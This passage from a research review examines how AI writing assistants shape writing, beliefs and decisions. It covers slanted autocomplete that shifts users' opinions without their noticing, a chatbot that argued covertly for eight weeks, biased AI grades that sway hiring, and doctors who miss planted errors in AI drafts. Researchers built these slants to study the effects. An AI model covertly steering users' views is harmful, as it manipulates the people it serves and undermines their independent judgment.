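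Sourati and colleagues found that AI rewriting also shifts how writers come across. They trained software to guess writers' traits from their original texts, then gave it the rewritten versions. Its accuracy fell by about six percentage points, and it tended to misjudge writers as older, less empathetic and, in speeches from the US Congress, Democrats. The software had learned only from human writing, so "older" may mean little more than "formal". Even so, a manager who uses the tone of a memo to judge how worried an analyst is may learn less when the memo was written with AI assistance.

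### Does the style change, or the meaning?

Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves a text's core meaning, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it changes the meaning. Much of this disagreement comes from the texts and measures they chose.

Sourati's team compared each rewritten text with its original using embeddings, and 87% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.95. Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs and rated their similarity at an average of 2.97 out of 3. Those 20 pairs were Reddit stories, which, unlike opinion essays and risk memos, contain no recommendation that an edit could soften or reverse.

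Rewrites with a similarity of 0.95 to their originals can also lean in one direction. If every text is a vector of length 1, two texts with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. At 0.95 the distance is 0.32, about as far as the models moved essays under the "minimal" instruction. The two studies used different embeddings, so this comparison is rough. Most rewrites can stay near their originals, as Sourati's test shows, while the remaining differences point the same way, as Abdulhai's test shows.

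But embeddings also register style. If a model makes every essay more formal, their embeddings may all move in one direction while their conclusions stay the same. To separate changes in style from changes in conclusions, researchers would need readers to compare what both versions of many texts conclude and how certain they are, without knowing which version came from a model.

Inoshita and colleagues come closer to this by rating several features of an argument separately. GPT-5 mini revised 1,375 student essays, each about either car-free cities or the US Electoral College. It revised each essay three times under different instructions, and GPT-5 scored the results. The table shows how much the variance between essays changed.

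| Feature of the essay | "Please improve" | Strengthen the argument, add counterarguments | Rewrite in your own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections between and within paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

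Essays became much more alike in coherence, while variation in the range of perspectives they considered rose by 4%, which is within chance. Much of the convergence in coherence was an improvement. Under the simplest instruction, the least coherent third of essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, while the most coherent third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. The convergence in structure was less welcome, because the most original essays became more conventional.

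GPT-5 may favor the work of a closely related model, so the measured gains in quality are less certain than they appear. A more basic limit is that no student saw or approved the revisions. Abdulhai's editing study and Sourati's rewrites also left out the author's review, so all three experiments measure what models do to text when nobody intervenes. Authors who read the changes might reject some of them, and only experiments that include the author, such as the one on money and happiness, can show how many shifts remain.

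### Would several assistants restore variety?

Research on the models gives little reason to expect that an organization could restore much variety by buying assistants from different companies. Models from three companies moved the self-driving car essays in the same direction. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which found that models from different companies give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that makes its choice of words more random, is not enough either, according to the review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025).

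Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with people in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. They analyzed essays by 247 participants, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay, spending about five minutes on each. Some participants worked alone, some received short comments from one assistant (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and some received comments from both, each with a different role. On argumentative essays, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

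The researchers extracted the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar they were across writers. The average similarity was 0.735 for people who worked alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant and 0.737 for those with two. The increase with one assistant was small but statistically significant. The assistants only commented on what people wrote, so an assistant that writes the whole draft might have a larger effect.

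With two assistants, the ideas were about as varied as those of people working alone. But the difference between two assistants and one fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065), so the experiment doesn't establish that two keep ideas more varied than one. It also can't separate the effect of the second model from that of the assigned roles, because no group had one model in two roles or two models without roles. Essays improved by a similar amount with one assistant or two, and writers with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

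The researchers randomly assigned either Claude or ChatGPT to each person in the group with one assistant. The group's ideas were still more alike than those of people working alone. Giving employees different products may therefore not be enough to restore variety, although the study doesn't compare this arrangement with one where everybody uses the same model.

Changing the instructions may affect the documents more than changing the model. In the table above, the same model roughly halved the variance in depth of argument under two instructions and nearly doubled it under the third. But the third instruction also told the model to add counterarguments to every essay, and the average score for range of perspectives rose from 1.62 to 3.43 out of 5. A standard instruction like this could make an organization's memos more varied in depth while pushing all of them toward a balanced view.

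More variety also wouldn't necessarily remove a lean. Kumar and colleagues measured how similar people's ideas were, not which conclusions those ideas supported.

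## Does working with an AI assistant change what people believe?

Working with an AI assistant can change what people believe, at least for a short time. In several experiments, people who wrote with an assistant slanted toward one opinion moved toward that opinion, usually without noticing the slant. In most of these experiments, researchers built in the slant on purpose and measured beliefs within minutes, so the size of any effect in an office is uncertain.

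The transport authority acts on an analyst's memo, whatever she privately thinks. But if writing the memo with the assistant also changes her mind, she can bring her new view to a meeting, a memo she writes without the assistant, or her check of a colleague's draft.

### Slanted suggestions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) were the first to show the effect on a public issue, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the model generate text in favor of social media for one group and against it for the other.

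The suggestions roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported the assistant's position. Some people probably accepted them to finish quickly, since those who took less than 160 seconds shifted the most. But people who spent four to six minutes on the post still shifted about half as much as that group. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had written with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Across all the answers, each assistant moved opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half its effect on the posts (0.5). Few people noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

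Jakesch's team also asked people at the end what they had believed before they started. The researchers had assigned the groups at random, so the answers should have been about the same in each, but they differed by 0.14 standard deviations, which the researchers attribute to the assistant. People may misremember their old opinion as closer to their new one. If so, asking employees whether an assistant changed their minds would miss part of the effect.

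Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested more topics in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

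In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favored testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments explain only part of the shift.

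About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. They probably hadn't already agreed with it. In Jakesch's experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none may well have started further from its position than average.

The second experiment had a stronger design, because the researchers asked its 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier answers toward its position, while people who wrote alone did not move.

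About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also disagreed that it had influenced them.

The researchers thought a warning would help, since people hadn't noticed the slant and similar warnings had worked against misinformation. They told some participants about the slant before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. One plausible reason is that a writer can't tell from a general warning which of her thoughts she would have had anyway. A warning afterwards also comes too late, because by then she has argued the case in her own words. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings may have to appear next to the suggestions as people write.

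The experiments don't show why writing changes attitudes. People may adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, or treat their own text as evidence of what they think. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily when people answer the survey.

### From finding ideas to judging them

Interviews with writers help explain how suggestions can influence people who reject them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then replayed the session for them and asked what they had been thinking at each point.

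People usually start writing by searching their memory for experiences and arguments. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished a thought. Writers stopped to read it and consider whether they agreed. They tended to accept it if they did, or if it at least didn't contradict their views. They then reworded it or added an example from their own lives, which made the idea feel like theirs. Bhat and colleagues use the term "reactive writing" for this shift from working out what one thinks to judging whether one agrees with a suggestion.

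The second question is much easier to satisfy. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another denied being influenced by the assistant because they had rejected some of its suggestions. Writers could reject any suggestion, but they couldn't see what a different assistant would have suggested.

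An analyst who checks a draft against the supplier's file is in much the same position. She keeps "92% on time" because it isn't wrong. If she had started from a blank page, she might have remembered the drivers' complaints first and built the memo around them.

Bhat's team reanalyzed 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch's experiment to see whether the pattern held more widely. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which fits the idea that they spent much of the saved time judging suggestions. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, the odds that they wrote about it were four times as high. In the text they wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

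These odds overstate the assistant's influence because it continued whatever people had already typed. Someone who began a sentence about loneliness was likely to get a suggestion about loneliness. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favorable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and the wider world. These findings come from the same sessions that Jakesch's team analyzed, so they help explain the original result but don't replicate it.

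All this evidence comes from suggestions that appear mid-sentence. Many employees instead ask for a complete draft, which interrupts them less but means they contribute even fewer of the ideas. An employee who writes down her own view before opening the assistant would avoid much of the problem. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three of these studies, told Science News that he does this.

### Learning a system's habits

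An employee may see an assistant's judgments thousands of times a year. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) studied the effect of repetition with a simple visual task. Participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. They then saw an image-recognition system's answer and could change their own. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the system classified about 65% that way because it had learned from slightly biased human answers and exaggerated the bias.

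The relevant answer is the first one, which people gave before they saw the system's answer for that set. They called 49.9% of the sets sad before they encountered the system. During 300 rounds with it, they called 56.3% sad on average, and 61.4% in the last block of rounds. They had learned the system's bias and were applying it to new cases.

A comparison group saw other people's answers instead and learned no such bias. Those answers were less biased to begin with, and participants also gave them less weight. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers told them that the AI was a person, they changed their answer in 17% of disagreements.

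If drafts work the same way, per-output review could become less effective with practice. A supervisor who reads hundreds of memos with low risk scores may come to see those scores as normal and accept a draft she would once have thought lenient. The shift would also be harder for the authority to measure. If its analysts have picked up the assistant's tendency to score risk low, the memos they write alone will have lower scores too, and comparing them with assisted memos will understate the effect.

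Working with an accurate algorithm can also improve people's own judgment. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own first estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points in 30 rounds, an increase equal to about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally strong.

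*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal* found a similar symmetry with text from ChatGPT. Descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's own choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. An assistant that judges more fairly or accurately than the staff could therefore improve their judgment even when they work without it.

People can keep a bias they learned from an AI after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute had people diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue, with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. The mistakes were easy to see, but people followed them and kept making them after the AI's help ended.

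Warnings helped in this kind of task, unlike in the essays. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people 60 tissue samples to classify with a biased AI and then 25 without it. Participants picked up less of the bias when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. But in a third experiment, people with AI support made more errors than people who worked alone, even after a warning.

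The results may differ from those of the essay experiments because the tissue samples had a visible right answer. Participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common, so someone who had been warned could look again. Nobody can check an opinion on standardized testing that way. A risk memo contains both kinds of judgment. A warning might lead an analyst to recount the late repair jobs, but it would do little to help her decide whether the supplier deserves a 4 or a 6.

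### Managers who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

In the experiments with slanted writing assistants, researchers chose which side the assistant took. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) tested ChatGPT without telling it what to favor. The participants were about 300 managers and executives, who resemble an organization's decision-makers more than paid online volunteers do.

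*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants looked at a recent chart of the share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, which had risen sharply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and asked for a second forecast. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the people who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a forecast with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

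A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' forecasts had improved. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes forecasts worse. Everyone was forecasting Nvidia's stock, and forecasts made on the same date were all judged against the same later price, so hundreds of them amount to little more than one test. If the stock had done better that month, the more optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate.

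The difference in direction is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the stock moved afterward. But no comparison group reconsidered on its own, so some of the $5.11 may not be due to ChatGPT. The version they used also lacked live market data, which current assistants can look up.

Tests suggest that the optimism may come from the models themselves. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give too much weight to a stock's recent performance and that their forecasts are optimistic compared with both past and later returns. Rewording the request reduced the overweighting only modestly, according to *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green. If a company's managers all consult such a model about a rising market, the company's judgment could therefore shift toward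 optimism without anyone intending it.

### What readers infer about the author

An assistant can also change beliefs in an organization without changing its user's mind, by giving colleagues the wrong idea of what the user thinks. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph, based on the writer's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. The writer could edit the AI's version until it reflected his or her opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

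Writers edited the AI version only 23% of the time, mostly lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. But on scales from 0 to 100, it made them seem to readers 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry than their own words did. The comparison excluded AI paragraphs that writers liked less than their own, so people would plausibly have sent out these distortions under their names.

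The greater extremity in Röttger's study seems to conflict with the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, in which heavy AI users wrote more neutral essays. The difference may come from the instructions. Röttger's writers gave the model their opinion and it argued their case, whereas the heavy users, who wrote about money and happiness, may not have told it which side to take. An analyst who asks whether to renew a contract may therefore get a memo that is too balanced, while one who has tentatively decided to renew may get a memo that states its conclusion too strongly.

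Writers who seemed unusually unconfident in their own paragraphs gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence with AI, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. Part of that gap is probably chance, because a paragraph that readers happen to rate as very hesitant will tend to be followed by a less hesitant one anyway. But perceived confidence also varied less overall among the AI-assisted paragraphs, with a standard deviation of 20.5 instead of 24.1.

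Suppose five analysts have doubts about a supplier, but each approves a memo that sounds confident. When they read one another's memos, each may conclude that the other four know something she doesn't, and drop her objection. The authority then acts with more confidence than any of the analysts had when they approved the memos.

Assisted text also influenced readers' own opinions more. In a follow-up with almost 8,000 people, AI paragraphs moved readers' agreement 1.4 points further toward the author's position on a 100-point scale than human paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had changed the impression of the author a lot, and was not detectable where AI had changed it little.

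The distortion was hard to remove. Warning writers about it did not make them edit more, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the added extremity. The researchers then trained software to choose, from several AI drafts, the one likely to misrepresent the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity by about 55%, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. Writers liked paragraphs that made them seem clear and confident, but readers tended to see those paragraphs as more extreme.

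These readers were strangers to the writers and had only a paragraph on a political issue to go on. Colleagues should misjudge each other less, because they know each other's habits and can ask questions. The problem is likely to be worse in large organizations, where the person making a decision may never have met the person who wrote the memo.

### From the laboratory to the office

The essay experiments used assistants that were far more slanted than a normal product. In Jakesch's study, judges rated 86% of the model's complete-sentence suggestions as supporting the intended side. The researchers chose a strong slant to learn what was possible. Nobody has established how much the effect shrinks with a weaker slant.

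If the shift in beliefs is proportional to the assistant's slant, an assistant with a tenth of the slant would move beliefs by about 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, so the existing studies could not have ruled out a shift this small. If half of all cases pass a cutoff, the same shift would change about 80 decisions in 10,000. An assistant may also have no consistent slant on the questions an organization cares about, in which case there would be no consistent shift to add up across assistants.

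Exposure was also brief. Jakesch's participants spent about six minutes on the whole task. Months of use might have a larger effect, as the growing bias in Glickman and Sharot's experiment suggests, or people might learn an assistant's habits and discount them. Long studies are rare. In one by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), a chatbot argued covertly for eight weeks and moved opinion by only about 1 percentage point.

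Most participants had no special knowledge of the subject and nothing to lose by being wrong. An analyst who has dealt with a supplier for years has more knowledge to check a draft against, and she may have to answer for the decision. But expertise does not fully protect people from being influenced. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. The executives in the Nvidia experiment were also experienced managers, though not necessarily experienced at forecasting share prices.

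It is also unclear how long the changes last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes soon after the writing task and did not test whether the changes persisted for weeks. An analyst may well return to her earlier view of a supplier after talking to colleagues and hearing from drivers. But her memo will stay the same, and the next analyst will read it as what she thought.

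## What do people catch when they check one AI draft at a time?

People who check AI drafts catch many errors, but they miss some dangerous ones and often keep advice that differs from what they would have written. The most detailed evidence comes from doctors' replies to patients' online messages. Researchers can compare the reply a doctor writes unaided, the AI draft, and the draft after a doctor has edited it.

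### How drafts changed doctors' advice

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, made this comparison with six cancer doctors at a Boston hospital in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 100 imaginary cases, each with a patient's question about a symptom, and a cancer specialist edited them for realism. The six doctors first answered questions as they would at work, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send. Two other doctors recorded which of ten kinds of content each reply contained.

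The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. In content, the edited drafts differed clearly from the doctors' own replies but not detectably from the unedited drafts. The unedited drafts were less likely than the doctors' replies to include an instruction to come in, urgently or otherwise, or a description of what the doctor would do next. They were more likely to include an explanation of the condition, self-care advice and a plan in case things got worse. Patients who received the edited drafts would therefore have learned more but probably received fewer direct instructions.

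The doctors judged that the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings and a risk of death in one. These risks came mostly from drafts that misjudged or understated how urgent the case was. In 77% of ratings, the doctors said the draft made them more efficient.

### Does more agreement mean better advice?

When two doctors answered the same patient, their replies agreed more if both had started from the draft. Chen's team measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

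κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the study, the average kappa was 0.10 for unaided replies and 0.52 for edited drafts. Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two doctors review the same patients and each tells half of them to come in. By chance alone, they would agree on half of the patients. With a kappa of 0.10 they would agree on 55%, and with a kappa of 0.52, on 76%.

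Chen and colleagues give two readings of this result. The favorable one is that drafts make care more consistent, since a patient's advice should not depend on which doctor opens the message. The other is that doctors adopted the model's assessment of the patient instead of using the model to phrase their own. Both can be true, and kappa can't show which matters more because it measures agreement, not accuracy. If two doctors send the same draft unedited, their kappa is 1 even if the draft is wrong. The low starting value is also hard to interpret, because a doctor leaves out much of what she thinks in a 34-word reply, and two doctors who agree about a patient can still mention different things.

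To decide between the readings, we need to know which replies were better. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison for simpler questions. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They found both kinds of assisted answer more accurate, more complete and less harmful than the unaided ones. Part of that advantage probably reflects effort, because the unaided answers averaged only 90 characters, about a quarter of the length of the assisted ones.

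The surgeons who could edit drafts directly changed only 34 of their 144. One left in a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair in the shower or bath after one week. He explained that he would have said two, but didn't consider one week "completely wrong". Another surgeon pointed out that a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same advice. But if every surgeon lets "one week" stand, the hospital ends up with a standard that nobody there chose. The standard may be a good one, and each surgeon who approved it acted reasonably.

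### Planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what doctors notice. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI drafts, in a simulation, and planted a serious error in four of the drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

- a mistake in the name of a drug;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
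- a reply about a stomach bug to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, which contained four errors in all. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

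Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An organization that counts how often its staff edit drafts therefore learns little about how often they catch mistakes.

All the doctors worked with drafts, so the results don't show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis even without one. Doctors may also take less care with imaginary patients than with real ones.

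### False statements, omissions and emphasis

Some problems require more knowledge to notice than others when a reviewer sees only the message and the draft. The table's first two examples come from Sharma's and Biro's experiments, and the third is invented.

| Problem | Example | What the reviewer needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "No food for six hours" before cataract surgery, when two hours is enough | The correct fact |
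| Omission | No advice to get urgent help for a possible blood clot | Her own list of what the reply should contain |
| Shift of emphasis | Five sentences on self-care, then one suggesting an appointment | An idea of what she or her colleagues would normally have stressed |

A reviewer can check a false statement by looking it up. To notice an omission, like the missing complaints in the bus-repair memo, she has to think through the case herself, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save. Even a complete list of topics won't help her notice a shift of emphasis, because every topic is there and every sentence is true. A doctor who wrote her own reply and compared it with the draft might still see nothing unusual, because doctors' own replies vary so much. The unaided replies in Chen's study agreed with each other hardly more than they would by chance, so an unusual emphasis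 would not have stood out.

The evidence for this order is weaker than the argument for it. In Biro's experiment, 15 of the 20 doctors missed the ketoacidosis error, but most doctors also missed the errors in the drug name and the vaccine advice, even though both were false statements. Four errors and 20 doctors are too few to rank the types of error.

Research on dictated notes shows that human review can remove most errors when the reviewer has something to compare the text with. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from speech recognition software to a professional transcriptionist and then to the doctor who had dictated each one. The software left a clinically significant error in 63.6% of the notes. That share fell to 14.7% after the transcriptionist's edits and 7.8% after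 the doctor's review. Transcriptionists can normally check the text against the recording, and the doctor had examined the patient and dictated the note.

Missing words (deletions) were slightly harder to fix than other errors. After both reviews, there were 4.7% as many deletions as in the software's version, compared with 3.7% as many other errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-drafted medical notes, also suggests that reviewers find omissions especially hard to spot.

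A study of real messages at Stanford weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. The model found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Clinicians were good at avoiding drafts that had the wrong patient's name or data, or an incomplete answer. Failures to escalate a case and missing advice on when to seek help were relatively more common in the drafts they used.

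Those increases were at most 1.1 percentage points, or one or two errors among the 132 drafts. The model that looked for errors assigned exactly the same labels as a doctor in only half of the 100 messages the doctor reviewed. It also examined the drafts rather than the replies clinicians sent, so some clinicians may have added the missing advice.

### Most drafts never reach a patient

In the experiments, doctors had to deal with a draft for every message, but at work they can ignore it and usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several trials in real inboxes, where clinicians initially used 12% to 20% of drafts. In one of these trials, use rose to 36% after nurses joined. Clinicians in that trial used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Examples from another trial suggest that doctors kept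 the draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance, the opposite of what Chen's team found.

Better instructions to the model can increase the use of its drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a study of 75 health workers in New York, use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined the instructions. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found that adoption in practice was low and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts.

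In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analyzed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. The clinicians started from the AI draft 58% of the time, which is one of the higher rates. The rate ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopedics. By one measure of word overlap, 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft. The median reply among these contained 86% of the draft's words, so clinicians who accepted a draft tended to keep most of it.

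The headline figure may understate how much drafts shaped the other 302 replies that started from them. By a second measure, these replies contained a median of 58% of the draft's words, compared with 16% for replies that started from a blank page. Using drafts didn't save time overall, because clinicians spent longer reading before they began to write.

Drafts have less effect overall when clinicians rarely use them. Suppose the share of replies telling patients to come in is ten percentage points lower among edited drafts than among unaided replies. If clinicians start a fifth of their replies from a draft, the share across the whole inbox falls by only two points. The true effect may be even smaller, because clinicians can choose the drafts they already agree with. But a clinician who reads a draft and then writes her own reply may still borrow from it. In one trial in Hu's review, doctors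 with access to drafts wrote longer replies without spending more time writing.

These trials mostly used GPT-4, whose drafts often differed from clinicians' own replies in style and content. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes this mismatch as a choice between extra editing and sending patients poor advice. Newer models probably write drafts that clinicians find easier to accept. That would improve individual replies but also remove much of the dilution.

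### Overruling the AI and still following its lean

An AI can shift a group's hiring and lending decisions even when the people in charge often overrule it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well on a task or repaid more money.

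About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally but not closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they trusted it too little.

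Yet the AI changed whom the group chose. Participants who decided alone tended to favor women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those who used the generic AI tended to favor men. The generic AI also made participants' choices less favorable to Italians. Someone watching a single participant would have seen a professional disagree with the AI nearly half the time, which looks like independent judgment. The bias showed up only when the researchers compared whole groups. As with the slanted writing assistants, telling people about the bias did not prevent it from affecting them.

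The fair AI had a similar influence in a direction most organizations would welcome, but it didn't remove bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences mattered as much with an AI as without one. The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit discrimination by high-risk systems, but *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary for policymakers, calls such oversight insufficient on its own.

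People may follow a biased AI much more closely in other settings. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a hiring experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90% of the time. People without the AI chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

### First answers, effort and attention

Anchoring and automation bias could both explain why reviewers accept so much, but only automation bias depends on the answer coming from a machine.

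Experience makes people less likely to be misled by a wrong suggestion, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better with wrong suggestions, but their share of correct ratings still dropped to 45.5%, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. This suggests that some of the problem is ordinary anchoring, which a colleague's draft would also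 cause.

People who form their own answer first seem harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw advice, and could then change their answer. They switched to an AI's wrong answer at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The task differs too much from reading mammograms for a direct comparison, and the experiment didn't test whether people notice omissions. But an office reviewer usually reads the draft before forming her own answer, so her position is closer to the radiologists'.

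The effort of correcting a draft also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 Americans check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

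This casts doubt on Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that hospitals might require doctors to justify their edits as a safeguard. If a doctor has to write an explanation when she changes a draft but not when she accepts it, accepting becomes the easier choice. A fairer rule would require the same effort for both.

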